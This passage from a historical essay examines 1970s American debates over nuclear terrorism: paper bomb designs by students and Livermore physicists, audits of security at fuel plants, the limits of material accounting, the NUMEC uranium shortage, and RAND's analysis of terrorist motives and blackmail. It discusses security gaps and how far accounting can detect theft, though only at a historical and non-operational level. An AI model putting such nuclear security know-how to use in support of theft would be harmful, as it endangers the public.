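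Phillips handed in his paper in May 1976. Dyson gave it an A and took it out of circulation. In *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, an article for Princeton's alumni magazine, Gregg Lange remembers the campus arguing for months over whether the design would work. Dyson wrote a few years later that the question had no meaning because the sketch was far too rough. He thought Phillips had learned the principles quickly and well, but he got "the shivers" from how fast and easily a twenty-year-old had gathered the information.

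So Phillips's A was for research and physics, and Dyson never certified that the bomb would explode. Phillips's result is therefore weaker than Livermore's, where experienced designers judged a much more detailed design. His claim about "almost any intelligent person" doesn't follow, because a middling physics student at Princeton is still well above average in physics, and few people have a supervisor like Dyson.

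By April 1979 The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, had counted three undergraduates who had independently designed "workable" bombs, including a Harvard student with a B-minus in a physics course. "Workable" was the newspaper's own description, in an opinion piece against government secrecy, not a weapons expert's finding.

The student designs are also hard to interpret because newspapers reported on students who designed a bomb but not on those who tried and gave up. Nobody knows how many students tried, and three successes in three attempts would mean something very different from three in three hundred. This objection applies much less to the Livermore experiment, because the laboratory set the task and the rules before it knew the outcome.

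### What a paper design leaves out

Livermore's experiment refuted the claim that nobody can design a bomb without access to secrets, which took only one success. Paper designs could not show that a terrorist group would end up with a working weapon, however many succeeded, because the group would have to do several things that no physicist or student in these exercises attempted.

A small group would first have to get the material. The Livermore physicists assumed that their country could produce it, and a student could simply assume a successful theft. The group would then have to handle the material without poisoning or irradiating its own members, or causing an accident that gave it away. It would have to build the bomb from drawings, with people who had probably never done such work. It would have to keep the secret throughout and, if anyone noticed the theft, finish the job while the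 police and the army searched for it.

Frank thought the Livermore design was good, but he had doubts about the step from a design on paper to an actual bomb. After the Second World War, many people had believed that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. Frank conceded that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he argued that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on "knowledge and understanding". Historians of technology now call this tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up through practice and from experienced colleagues. A good cook who writes down a recipe leaves out much without noticing, and a beginner finds out what was missing when the dish fails. A group working in secret, with material it could not replace, would have few chances to learn from failure.

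Having to work in secret and evade the police makes a larger difference than it may seem to. The Livermore team ran two years over schedule, and one of its members left for another job. Such problems are minor in a laboratory, but in a conspiracy a long delay gives the police more time, and anyone who leaves may talk.

A group with a sound design and a 70 percent chance of getting through each of the five steps (theft, handling, manufacture, secrecy and pursuit) would have about a 17 percent chance of getting through all of them. The figures are invented, and the steps are not really independent, since a well-organised group would probably do better at all of them. But the calculation already assumes a sound design, so proving that the design is sound would not change the 17 percent.

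### Designers against builders

The dispute of the 1970s was mostly about manufacture. Jenkins looked back on it in *Nuclear Terror* (2007), a *Washington Times* commentary reprinted by RAND, the research organisation where he worked. In his account, bomb designers tended to argue that the principles were by then well known, and that terrorists with the material could therefore probably make a crude weapon. Those who built bombs remained sceptical, because building one involved "more than equations on paper". Jenkins, who had no expertise in weapons, did not take a side and turned instead to the motives of terrorists.

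Taylor was the best known of those who stressed the principles. Willrich and Higinbotham agreed with him, and Phillips built his whole project on the same idea. People on the other side are harder to name, because Jenkins did not identify his sceptical builders and weapon makers are seldom free to explain in public what is difficult about their work. Opinion did not divide perfectly by profession either, since Frank was a designer and had made the sceptics' main point in the 1960s.

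Designers and builders each naturally thought their own part of the work decisive, since designers knew that the ideas were in the library and builders remembered what had gone wrong in the workshop. They were also using different standards. Builders were used to making weapons that had to be safe to store, fit a missile or an aircraft, and explode with a known force every time, while Taylor was talking about a device that might work once, badly. It was therefore consistent to believe that terrorists would never match a military weapon and that they might still destroy several city blocks.

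The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) tried to settle the dispute for Congress in 1977 and partly agreed with both sides. NZPA-Reuter's *Report points to threat of nuclear-plant raids*, a news agency story from that April, quotes OTA's finding that a small group without access to classified literature "could possibly design and build" a crude nuclear explosive if it had the material. OTA warned that the result would be hard to predict and could be "a total failure" because of faulty design or construction. It still saw a clear possibility that a clever and competent group would get a significant nuclear explosion. It thought a national programme would be much more likely to succeed.

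NZPA-Reuter's story left out some of this caution. It opens by reporting that an atomic bomb could follow within days of the seizure of a nuclear fuel plant. OTA had made that estimate about a government that seized the plant after secretly preparing a weapon programme, not about terrorists. In *The Non-State Adversary*, the chapter of its report on terrorists and criminals, OTA concluded that some such groups "could possibly" make a crude device. It also noted that experts disagreed substantially about whether terrorists were likely to try.

 

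In the 1980s, J. Carson Mark, Taylor and several other former weapon designers wrote a joint paper on whether terrorists could build nuclear weapons. The Register's *The myth of the home-bake terror nuke 'cookbooks'* (2006) sums up their answer as "yes", followed by "a long tail of variables, caveats and troubles", some of which a group could not foresee. Taylor was not an independent judge of his own argument, but the paper was more guarded than his 1974 book with Willrich, in which the two men found it difficult to imagine a determined group failing once it had the material.

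Later official opinion has stayed close to that qualified yes. Bunn and Roth (2017) report that numerous government studies found it plausible that a sophisticated group could make a crude bomb. They stress, as Taylor had, that a crude and unreliable device is far easier to make than a military weapon. The word "sophisticated" excludes most terrorist groups and the lone student of the newspaper stories. All these findings assume that the group already has the material. In the 1970s, getting it depended on how well the plants guarded it and whether they would notice if some went missing.

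## What inspections and material accounts showed

Between 1972 and 1976, auditors and inspectors visited plants to check how easily a thief could get at nuclear material, and they found serious weaknesses at many of them. To learn whether any material was already missing, they had to rely on the plants' accounting records, which were much less informative than the visits.

### The audit of 1973

The General Accounting Office (GAO) based its 1973 report on visits to three plants in the summer of 1972. All three belonged to private companies that held an AEC licence and also did contract work for the AEC. The auditors did not name them, because the plants held classified material. They assessed whether each plant's security as a whole could prevent, detect or respond to a theft, regardless of what the rules required.

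The auditors judged security inadequate at two of the three plants. At one, they counted 13 weaknesses in the perimeter fence, including broken gate locks and holes large enough for a person to get through. Only one guard was on duty at a time, and he walked the same route at the same hours. None of the plant's four guards had met the AEC's standard for using a weapon. At the other inadequate plant, only three of 11 guards had met it. The auditors set off an alarm there and waited about half an hour, but nobody came. Neither plant had a plan for responding to a theft.

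The third plant was "reasonably adequate". It had concrete vaults with motion alarms, 16 qualified guards and an agreement to call the local police every hour. To test the agreement, the auditors had the plant miss a call. The police tried to phone within 15 minutes and then sent a car, which went to the wrong plant, 14 miles away.

AEC inspectors had visited all three plants in the first half of 1972 and rated nearly everything "good". They were checking compliance with rules that required little more than a locked building with either an alarm or a patrol every four hours. The AEC did not count the damaged fence as part of the plant's security system, so the holes did not violate the rules. At the plant where nobody answered the alarm, an inspector had written in 1971 that protection exceeded the requirements in some respects, but that the procedures were not designed to stop an employee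 from taking material out.

In its reply, the AEC agreed that security at the two plants was inadequate. It said the plants had not met its requirements, and that its inspectors should have cited them if conditions had been the same when the inspectors visited. The auditors thought the requirements were too vague for anyone to tell whether a plant had met them. The AEC sent inspectors back in July 1972, and their findings supported the auditors' view. The inspectors confirmed many of the weaknesses but found only three breaches of the rules at the two plants.

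The AEC already knew that its rules needed improvement. In September 1970 its general manager had set up a task force on the management of special nuclear material. A year later, the members who studied physical protection recommended clearer and stricter rules, tighter control of access, better inspections and closer contact with the police. By the summer of 1972 the AEC had drafted some new rules but published none. It proposed rules for licensees in February 1973 and issued new ones for contractors that June.

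It took seventeen months to get from a recommendation to a proposed rule, which the auditors called slow. That is not unusual for a government agency, but many of the faults could be fixed with just a new padlock or a bag of cement. One company sealed an opening in a storeroom wall within an hour of the auditors' tour.

The AEC generally accepted GAO's recommendations and said it was already acting on them. It now wanted plants to be secure against anything short of a "significant armed attack", and the hardest recommendation to carry out was to define that term. One industry organisation similarly objected to paying for strict security against "an unnamed and ill-defined threat".

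### Fifteen plants against three attackers

In January 1976 the NRC began to inspect 15 licensed plants. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had taken over the AEC's weapons and research work, joined the inspections that March. Each plant had to be able to stop either of two threats the NRC had defined: a single dishonest employee in any position, or three well-trained outsiders with legally obtainable weapons, possibly helped by one insider.

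NRC and ERDA's *Joint ERDA-NRC Task Force on Safeguards* (1977) gives the position at the end of May 1976:

| | Could stop the employee | Could not stop the employee |
|---|---|---|
| **Could stop the outsiders** | 8 plants | 1 plant |
| **Could not stop the outsiders** | 4 plants | 2 plants |

*The Non-State Adversary* passed on to Congress the finding that 8 of the 15 plants were adequate, but this was after several months of repairs. On their first visits, the inspectors had found that every plant needed improvements before it could be sure of stopping these threats. The most common faults were in controlling who could reach the material, searching people on the way out and getting armed help in time. The licensees were generally complying with the regulations, as in 1972, but nobody had told them before what size of attack they were supposed to defeat.

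Three was also a small number of attackers to test against. The Rosenbaum report had proposed 15, and the NRC's own staff had estimated six to eight. The task force wanted plants to be ready within two years for violent assaults and for conspiracies among employees. It had no evidence that anyone was planning a theft and described its recommendation as a judgement about what was prudent. The NRC soon asked for more protection. According to GAO's *Assessment of Various Aspects of This Nation's Nuclear Safeguards Programs* (1980), the NRC and the departments of Energy and Defense each used a different estimate of the threat, so similar material received different levels of protection.

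The inspectors also visited three of ERDA's own sites for comparison. All three could easily have stopped the outsiders acting alone. None could reliably have stopped them if they had inside help and used stealth, and one could not reliably have stopped a dishonest employee. ERDA made quick repairs there too. Private ownership was therefore not the whole cause of the weaknesses, although the AEC had made them worse at private plants by relying on the material's price to give owners a reason to guard it.

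GAO's sample was very small. By its figures, 14 organisations that were both licensees and contractors had to follow the AEC's protection rules, and it visited plants belonging to three. If only two of the 14 had been inadequate, auditors who picked three at random would have had about a 3 percent chance of finding both. More than two were therefore probably inadequate, unless GAO picked plants it already suspected, and it did not explain how it chose them. The audit proved that such weaknesses existed and that AEC inspectors had passed over them, but it could not establish how common they were.

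The 1976 review did not have this problem, since it covered the licensed fuel plants that held significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. But its verdicts were still the opinions of inspectors, who did not test them by staging attacks. Inspectors are also more reliable when they find fault than when they don't, because a clean report may only mean that they missed something. And an inspector who finds a hole in a fence may not be able to tell whether anyone has ever climbed through it.

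### Counting the material

Material accounting was meant to answer that last question. At intervals a plant stopped work, cleaned out its equipment and measured everything it had. The staff then compared the result with the books:

**material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

A hypothetical plant begins the year with 500 kilograms, receives 10,000 and ships out 9,900. It should have 600 kilograms left according to its books, but the staff measure 570, so 30 kilograms are unaccounted for.

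A thief may have taken the missing material, but there are more ordinary explanations. Uranium and plutonium pass through a plant as liquids, powders, pellets and scrap, some of which sticks to the pipes or leaves on contaminated gloves, and every measurement is slightly wrong. If a plant handles 10,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are uncertain by 0.5 percent of that amount, measurement error alone could explain a gap of up to 50 kilograms. That is ten times the 5 kilograms at which the AEC's physical protection rules began to apply. Even a gap of zero doesn't rule out a loss, because an error in the opposite direction can cancel it out.

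The uncertainty in material accounts grows with the size of the plant. OTA put it at about half a kilogram per inventory for a plutonium fuel factory of the mid-1970s, which might handle 600 kilograms a year. For a large reprocessing plant handling 15,000 kilograms a year, it would be 75 kilograms. Accounting could therefore detect fairly small losses in the industry that existed, but only much larger ones in the industry that Seaborg had forecast.

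Larger gaps were also ambiguous. US practice was to investigate when a gap exceeded twice the standard deviation of the measurements (a measure of their spread). OTA calculated that this would produce a false alarm in about one of every 20 inventories, even if nobody stole anything or made a mistake. If 15 plants each took six inventories a year, they could expect four or five false alarms annually. A manager who had seen several would naturally assume that the next one was false too.

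OTA still thought the accounts were worth keeping. They provided a check on whether guards and access controls had worked, and could help investigators find out what was missing, which part of the plant it had come from, and who had been responsible for it. They were perhaps the best way to detect someone taking a little material at a time.

The NRC and ERDA caused confusion in August 1977 when they released totals for missing material. GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) points out that these differed from the figures the agencies had formally given to GAO and Congress.

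A few days before the release, Lee Gossick, the NRC's most senior staff official, told a House subcommittee that the NRC did not rely on material accounts alone, since plants also had physical security. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council replied that no statistical method could distinguish ordinary losses from theft, and that the NRC could not rely on the physical security either. *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues, 1978), an internal NRC investigation, reproduces part of the exchange.

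Gossick's point was sound in principle, because a gap in a plant's material accounts is less worrying if nobody could have stolen from the plant. But it offered no reassurance about the years before July 1970, when the most famous gap arose and licensees had no physical protection rules to follow.

### The missing uranium at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, or NUMEC, made reactor fuel at Apollo, Pennsylvania. Its founder and president was Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had helped develop the reactor for the first nuclear submarine. After a routine inventory in early 1965 revealed a shortage of highly enriched uranium, the AEC sent in its own experts. They found that the plant had built up a shortage of 178 kilograms of uranium-235 since it opened. Known kinds of processing loss could explain about 84 kilograms of this, but not the other 94.

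Writers on the case use many different figures because they count different things. Mattson, in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents with a commentary, gives the main ones:

| Uranium-235 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 94 kg | The part of the shortage that the AEC could not explain in 1966, often given as "200 pounds" |
| 178 kg | The whole shortage found in the AEC's investigation of 1965–66 |
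| 269 kg | The shortage up to the end of 1968 |
| 337 kg | What the NRC expected in 1982 to remain missing after the plant's dismantling |

NUMEC maintained that the unexplained part of the missing uranium had gone the same way as the rest, in scrap, residues and other losses. Charles Keller, who led the AEC's outside checks on the plant's uranium accounts, also suspected sloppy work and bad records. He thought that a theft of even 50 kilograms would have taken a great deal of collusion. But he told the FBI in 1979 that if he wanted to be a thief, he would choose a plant run this carelessly.

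Dismantling the plant gave the waste theory some support. Workers recovered 95 kilograms of uranium-235, and the owner estimated that another 31 were in the walls and floors. Together that was more than a quarter of the 463 kilograms missing over the plant's lifetime. More may be in a waste dump that the company used. According to *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017), digging up the dump may be the only way to find out.

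The other explanation is that someone at the plant sent uranium to Israel for its nuclear weapons programme. Shapiro strongly supported Israel and often met Israeli officials, some of whom worked for its intelligence services. But NUMEC had a joint company with the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission, so he would have met Israeli officials often whether or not he was giving them uranium. He denied that any uranium had been diverted and said he had never knowingly dealt with foreign intelligence officers. The government never charged him.

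In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that in 1965 he had seen men loading what he took to be containers of highly enriched uranium onto a truck, with papers for a shipment to Israel. His account, if true, would nearly settle the matter, but he gave it 15 years later, after he had lost his job because of a dispute with the plant's new owner.

The strongest evidence is an analysis that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has not released. The CIA reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona in 1968, and traced them to the government plant in Ohio that supplied NUMEC. In Mattson's collection, only a note by Seaborg mentions the link to Ohio, which two government inspectors had told him about in 1978. The note adds that the United States had also sold such uranium to Israel openly. Mattson answers that the uranium sold openly was enriched to 93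 percent, while the traces were enriched to 97.7 percent, a grade made only for American naval reactors. That would be a very good answer if the traces were of that grade, but Mattson himself does not claim to be certain that they were.

People who saw more of the secret evidence did not agree either. CIA officials told the NRC in 1978 that they had no hard evidence but considered a diversion "a likely possibility". The year before, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had written to him that for every piece of evidence there was another that supported the opposite conclusion. GAO reviewed the case in 1978 and could not rule out a diversion. The government released that review 32 years later, and the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) said that it only highlighted the mystery. In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade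 uranium from the United States?* (2014), Gilinsky and Mattson write that the evidence persuaded them that it did. Victor Gilinsky was an NRC commissioner in the 1970s, so his opinion deserves some weight, but the public evidence is not conclusive.

The case might have been solvable in 1965. But NUMEC's records were so poor that GAO could not work out when or how the losses had happened, as McTiernan and colleagues recount, and the AEC did not press for a criminal investigation. On 14 February 1966, Seaborg told Congress that there was no reason to call in the FBI because there was no evidence or suspicion of a crime. The same day, his staff told the commissioners that the AEC's accounting system was based on the assumption that companies were honest and might not reveal a deliberate diversion. A wide-ranging criminal investigation did not begin until 1976.

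For the argument about terrorists, the AEC's inability to trace the uranium matters more than where it went. The accounts failed to reveal a theft for years if insiders took the uranium, and could not rule one out if it was thrown away with the rubbish. The case is not evidence of what terrorists wanted, because the suspected customer was a government.

### James Conran's list

James Conran, an engineer at the NRC, told the House subcommittee that he believed there had been other thefts. He spoke at the hearing where Cochran and Gossick disagreed. Gossick testified that the NRC had no evidence that anyone had stolen a significant amount of special nuclear material. Gilinsky later wrote to Congress that this was not his view, and that nobody could make such a categorical statement. Two congressmen accused Gossick of seriously misrepresenting the facts, which led to the internal investigation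 by McTiernan and colleagues. The investigators recommended that the NRC's experts also examine Conran's other cases and publish what they found.

In *Response to Recommendation from the OIA/OGC Inquiry into the Testimony*, Smith (1978), the head of the NRC's safeguards office, counted 51 separate allegations in Conran's papers. He set aside 44 because they concerned rumours or attempted swindles, did not involve special nuclear material, or involved less than three grams of nuclear material. In one of the remaining seven cases the owners had recovered the material, and in two Smith concluded that it had been buried as waste.

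That left four cases unresolved. A fuel rod had disappeared from storage at Chalk River, a Canadian nuclear laboratory, and two small fuel plates had vanished from an inspector's desk in New York over a weekend in 1968. The other two cases were the unexplained shortages at NUMEC and at a plant in Erwin, Tennessee.

Smith slightly undercounted the open cases, which favored the NRC. One case he attributed to buried waste was the loss at Los Alamos of six small metal discs, which people might easily have mistaken for rubbish. But he admitted in his detailed notes that he could not rule out theft, so the number of open cases should be five. He also had to rely on old files, some of them obscure, and Conran did not answer his two requests for more information.

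Conran was right that people had stolen nuclear material. In 1966 two men took 20 fuel elements from a British power station and drove them to London, where their buyer never appeared. In 1970 somebody stole two drums of uranium concentrate from a company in Wyoming, and soon afterwards sellers offered uranium at half the market price. But none of the stolen uranium was enriched, so it was not much use to a bomb-maker. The thefts show that some people would steal uranium for money, as Willrich and Taylor had feared, and that they had trouble finding a buyer.

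By June 1978 the NRC had changed its wording on NUMEC from "no evidence" of a diversion to "no conclusive evidence" that one had or had not taken place. The new wording was more accurate, because "no evidence" suggests that a proper search found nothing.

Thirty of the 51 entries on Conran's list involved no nuclear material. Many of these were bomb threats, prowlers, or letters from people who claimed to have an atomic bomb. Smith classed the letters as apparent hoaxes.

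## The study of terrorists and the record of incidents

Jenkins, a historian who directed RAND's research on terrorism, mainly wanted to know whether any organised group wanted a nuclear bomb, which weapon designers and plant inspectors could not find out. He concluded that most terrorists had good reasons not to kill thousands of people and would gain more from a hoax or a minor attack than from a bomb. He still wanted strong safeguards, because he could not be sure that every group would reason this way.

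### What RAND had to go on

RAND started studying terrorism in 1973, the year after three Japanese gunmen killed about 25 people at Lod airport in Israel and Palestinian gunmen attacked the Munich Olympics. The State Department and a Defense Department research agency paid for the early work, much of it on hostage-taking. By 1977, about 40 percent of RAND's terrorism research had dealt with whether terrorists would "go nuclear", according to *Rand's Research on Terrorism* (Jenkins, 1977).

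The researchers reviewed 77 international hostage-takings and interviewed many former hostages, but there were hardly any serious nuclear incidents to study. So when Sandia Laboratories in New Mexico hired RAND in 1975 to describe the people who might attack nuclear plants, the researchers collected cases of comparable crimes from elsewhere. These included well-planned burglaries and armed robberies, seizures of buildings, small commando raids and industrial sabotage.

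This was a sensible way to estimate what attackers could do. A gang that breaks into a bank vault shows what skills and equipment criminals can assemble. But bank robbers want money, so their crimes reveal little about who might want to destroy part of a city. Jenkins called the question of motive "far more difficult", and his team was still working on it in August 1977. He had been publishing his own answer since 1975, and he described part of it as speculation that came before the research.

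### Violence for an audience

Jenkins explained his theory of terrorism in *High Technology Terrorism and Surrogate War* (1975), a paper he finished that January. He traced the idea to Mao Tse-tung, whose guerrillas were too weak to defeat an army in the field and so fought partly to win over the people watching. Rebels in the European colonies later carried out attacks of almost no military value, counting on public opinion to make the colonial power leave. International terrorists took this to an extreme, choosing their violence for its effect on an audience that television had made worldwide.

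On this theory, nuclear blackmail ought to appeal to terrorists. The word "atomic" already frightened people, so a blackmailer would have to do less to scare them. Even if scientists all agreed that a group making such a threat probably could not blow up a city, Jenkins doubted that anyone would believe them or want to test the claim.

Under the same theory, terrorists had little reason to carry out such a threat. Jenkins pointed out that they could already have caused mass casualties by easier means than making an atomic bomb, but had not. He thought this restraint was partly moral, since most terrorists were not wanton killers, and partly practical, since a high death toll seldom helped a cause and could provoke a backlash. A backlash was especially dangerous for a group that lived among its victims.

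Terrorists had also passed up easier ways to kill large numbers of people, and the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon can't explain that. This is good evidence of restraint, but not proof. Some groups may have lacked the skill or not thought of these methods, and Jenkins himself wrote in 1979 that people exaggerated how easy it was to murder thousands.

The Lod attack also fitted the theory badly. The gunmen fired into a crowd of passengers, many of whom were Christian pilgrims from Puerto Rico, and they did not have to live among the survivors. Jenkins acknowledged that deliberately indiscriminate killing and travelling abroad to do it were both recent. *The Non-State Adversary* quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who feared that Lod might foreshadow the random killing that a nuclear weapon would cause.

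### Hoaxes before bombs

In testimony to a committee of the California State Assembly on 19 November 1975, published as *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), Jenkins argued that the main attraction of a nuclear act was the fear and publicity it would bring, and that most terrorists were not interested in widespread destruction. He thought hoaxes were possible, and urged the country to develop its safeguards while there was still time.

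His best-known line dates from that year: "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." The reasoning is that terrorists kill to get attention. A small, weak group has to shock people to be noticed, and a few deaths may be enough. Killing more people would bring more attention, but at some point the harm to the group would outweigh it. Thousands of deaths would drive away sympathisers, make the public support a ruthless crackdown and perhaps split the group, so that a disgusted member betrayed it.

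Nuclear energy made it easier for terrorists to get attention. A failed attack on a nuclear plant might cause almost as much alarm as a successful one, and a well-publicised hoax could frighten people as much as a real weapon if they could not tell the difference. Terrorists could exploit the fear of a nuclear explosion without stealing nuclear material, building anything or killing anyone. Jenkins therefore expected hoaxes and low-level incidents long before mass killing.

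Willrich and Taylor had left open whether organised crime would take part. Jenkins doubted that it would, and in a passage of the 1975 paper that OTA reprinted he called organised crime "a conservative, service-oriented industry" with too much to lose from nuclear blackmail. Analysts at the MITRE Corporation, however, also writing in 1975, had little doubt that members of organised crime would steal special nuclear material for somebody else if the fee were high enough. The two views are compatible, since a gang might refuse to threaten a city but still sell to someone who would.

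In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), Jenkins considered a nuclear explosion and the deliberate scattering of radioactive material the least likely dangers. Low-level incidents and hoaxes were more likely, and would probably cause more inconvenience and political trouble than danger. The chance of a serious incident might rise slowly as nuclear plants multiplied and knowledge spread, but he believed there was time to develop better safeguards first. He advised the country to assume that terrorists would attempt some kind of nuclear action and to prepare for it, without exaggerating the threat enough to hold back nuclear development the country needed.

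### A "prudent agnostic"

Jenkins gave the fullest statement of his position in *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977), a speech to an Arms Control Association conference in Washington that May. He began by conceding that somebody outside government could probably build a crude bomb, and that some existing groups had the resources to try or could get them. But he knew of no terrorist or criminal group that had tried to acquire nuclear material for a weapon, or had even discussed doing so.

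He took little comfort from this, because a group might make its plans without leaving any clues. But he rejected the idea that small incidents would naturally lead to large ones. Terrorists generally avoided well-guarded targets and used simple weapons, and they had not yet done all the damage they could with those. Going from submachine guns and dynamite to a nuclear bomb would be a "quantum jump", and he could not see what purpose it would serve. The people most willing to kill indiscriminately were a few of the mentally disturbed, who were also the least able to get a bomb.

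Jenkins thought the public debate had become almost theological. People he called "Apocalypticians", at one extreme, believed that if something bad can be done, someone bad will do it, and they saw every minor theft or act of sabotage as a sign of worse to come. Disbelievers, at the other extreme, asked where the evidence was after more than 30 years of the nuclear age. Jenkins described himself as a "prudent agnostic". He did not know whether terrorists would go nuclear, but thought the consequences might be too serious for society to take the chance. He therefore favoured heavy security and slow decisions on matters such as the use of plutonium.

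Critics of the nuclear industry could selectively cite his view that nuclear terrorism was possible and his advice to go slowly on plutonium, while defenders could cite his view that a bomb was the least likely threat. His position was consistent, but like Willrich and Taylor's, it gave officials no way to judge how much security was enough. His emphasis had also shifted. In 1976 he warned against alarm that might hold back nuclear development, and a year later he recommended delay on plutonium, the part of that development that most worried people like Taylor.

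### When the restraints might fail

In 1979 the Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Department asked Jenkins to suppose that a serious act of nuclear terrorism had already happened. The resulting paper, *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism* (1979), revisited the argument about motives, with more attention to what might overcome the restraints, before turning to the aftermath.

Jenkins first argued that terrorists were not uniquely irrational. Others at the colloquium for which he wrote the paper thought terrorists were more likely than governments to use a nuclear weapon. He suspected that they overrated the rationality of states and underrated that of terrorists. Larger terrorist groups had internal politics, argued about strategy and weighed the consequences of what they did. These groups therefore had the most reasons not to explode a bomb, and they were also the most likely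 to have the money, expertise and discipline to get one.

Jenkins then listed circumstances in which this might not hold:

- A group with a vision of the end of the world might not care about losing supporters.
- A long campaign might brutalise its members, or give them comrades to avenge.
- They might see people of another race, language or religion as less than human.
- A group facing defeat might decide to destroy what it could not have. For this he had an example in the Secret Army Organization, which fought to keep Algeria French and carried out a last wave of desperate terrorism in 1962.

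He also thought that a group might get hold of a nuclear weapon with no clear plan and then find a use for it. This weakens his argument about purpose, because the lack of any good reason to want a weapon is less reassuring if a group might get one anyway.

Most of the paper dealt with what would follow an attack. Jenkins expected tighter security at nuclear plants everywhere and "a bit more repressive" governments, which might search whole areas without warrants and hold suspects indefinitely. He doubted that nations would agree on much common action, because each would want to keep control of its own security. Other terrorists might copy the attack if it seemed to have worked, although few had the means. He predicted "an era of alarming hoaxes", because those without the means could bluff, and a government that had just seen one city bombed would hesitate to dismiss a second threat.

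### Blackmail as a bargain

Jenkins became more sceptical about nuclear blackmail as he worked on it. In January 1975 he thought it might give terrorists considerable political leverage. By May 1977 he could not see how they would turn so much destructive power into equally large political gains. A blackmailer has to strike a bargain with a government, and the bargain can break down in several ways.

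Nuclear blackmail can work only if the government believes the threat. In the mid-1970s ERDA assessed the technical side of each threat, while the FBI, working mainly from the message itself, judged the sender's state of mind. They usually tried to rule out that a threat was real, and if they succeeded, they treated it as a hoax. OTA warned that this would be hard if the sender knew a lot about nuclear technology. Even perfect records of American nuclear material would not prove that a threat was a hoax, because a blackmailer might have obtained the material abroad.

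The demand must also be one that a government can grant. Jenkins thought no government would abolish itself, permanently change its policy or hand over more nuclear weapons under threat, and a gang could not easily collect a ransom of billions of dollars. Governments could free prisoners or pay a few million dollars, but terrorists seldom needed a nuclear weapon to get those things, because hijacking an airliner or seizing an embassy was often enough. RAND's review of hostage cases found that kidnappers usually won at least part of what they asked for and ran little risk of capture or death.

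Finally, the blackmailer must be able to keep a promise not to detonate the weapon. Jenkins saw a dilemma in this. If the terrorists kept the weapon after the government gave in, they could come back with new demands, so the government had less reason to give in. If they surrendered it, they could no longer make the government keep its side of the bargain. That would matter little if they had demanded the release of a planeload of prisoners, but a great deal if they had demanded a change of policy, which the government could reverse the next day. The longer the terrorists held on to the weapon, the more likely it was that the police would find it or that somebody would betray them.

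Jenkins did not use a formula, but one makes the point clearer. A government that thinks only about the immediate danger should give in if:

**(chance of an explosion if it refuses − chance of an explosion if it gives in) × damage > cost of the demand**

Suppose, with invented figures, that an explosion would do $10 billion of damage, that the chance of one is 5 percent if the government refuses, and that meeting the demand would cost $200 million. If giving in removes the danger completely, it saves an expected $500 million, so the government should pay. If the terrorists keep the weapon and the chance only falls to 4 percent, giving in saves an expected $100 million, so the government should refuse. A blackmailer gains nothing from even an enormous threat if giving in would not reduce the danger.

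Nuclear blackmail would be a poor strategy for these reasons, but someone might still try it. Terrorists might misjudge the bargain, or governments might panic. Jenkins also saw that a firmer policy on ordinary hostage-taking could make nuclear blackmail more tempting, because a group that had repeatedly failed to free its prisoners might look for a threat no government could ignore. He thought Palestinian organisations might be an exception, since they had enough international recognition to gain something merely from possessing a nuclear weapon. OTA found that everything published on what nuclear blackmailers might demand was speculation, and that nobody had studied the subject systematically.

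### The incidents of 1969 to 1975

The best record of what people had actually done came from the AEC and later ERDA, which kept a list of threats and violence against American nuclear plants and related offices. For the seven years from 1969 to 1975, OTA reported 288 incidents:

| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb threats | 240 | 83% |
| Arson, attempted arson or suspicious fires | 22 | 8% |
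| Bombings or attempted bombings | 14 | 5% |
| Forced entry or other breaches of security | 12 | 4% |

That is about 41 incidents a year, of which 34 were only threats. Many of the fires were in office buildings where the AEC rented space, or at university laboratories. Jenkins counted four serious cases: two fires, a bombing, and the removal of a minute amount of plutonium, possibly by an employee. The fires and the bombing were serious only because they damaged property. He found that a Californian electricity company and a chain of supermarkets had fared no better than the nuclear industry.

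The list omitted a case of sabotage that did considerable damage at a reactor site, several thefts of radioactive material, and an intruder who reportedly wounded a night watchman, the only known casualty, at the Vermont Yankee power station in 1971. It also began in 1969, and OTA thought there had probably been earlier incidents. These omissions make the totals unreliable, but a theft of bomb material or a major attack on a plant would have been much harder to leave out than a prowler.

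No one had compiled a complete list for other countries, where some of the known incidents were worse. Terrorists briefly seized a reactor under construction in Argentina, and saboteurs did costly damage in France. Somebody planted a 40-pound bomb next to a reactor in Sweden. In Austria a man with a history of mental illness contaminated several railway coaches with radioactive material. The best organised operation was a smuggling ring in India that dealt in low-enriched uranium and had contacts in at least three countries. OTA found no evidence in these incidents that a group had tried to get material for a weapon.

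Extortion letters were a separate category. OTA counted 38 nuclear hoaxes between 1970 and 1976, in which people threatened to explode a nuclear device or scatter radioactive material, and the authorities found none of the threats credible. Richelson (2009), of the National Security Archive, reports that the government's nuclear bomb squad evaluated more than 100 threats and incidents between 1974 and 1996 but deployed for only about a dozen.

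Jenkins was right that hoaxes would be far more common than real threats, but the record gives less support to his explanation. He had argued that political terrorists would be drawn to nuclear acts that were dramatic but easy to carry out, which he thought would suit them best. Yet OTA's study of the hoaxes suggested that they appealed more to the mentally ill than to people with political or criminal aims, and by 1977 no known terrorist group had even claimed to have bomb material. Jenkins had also written that any nuclear action by terrorists would be sure of wide publicity. According to OTA, only a few of the incidents attracted international attention, though most were too minor to be a fair test of his claim.

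### Low odds and no second chance

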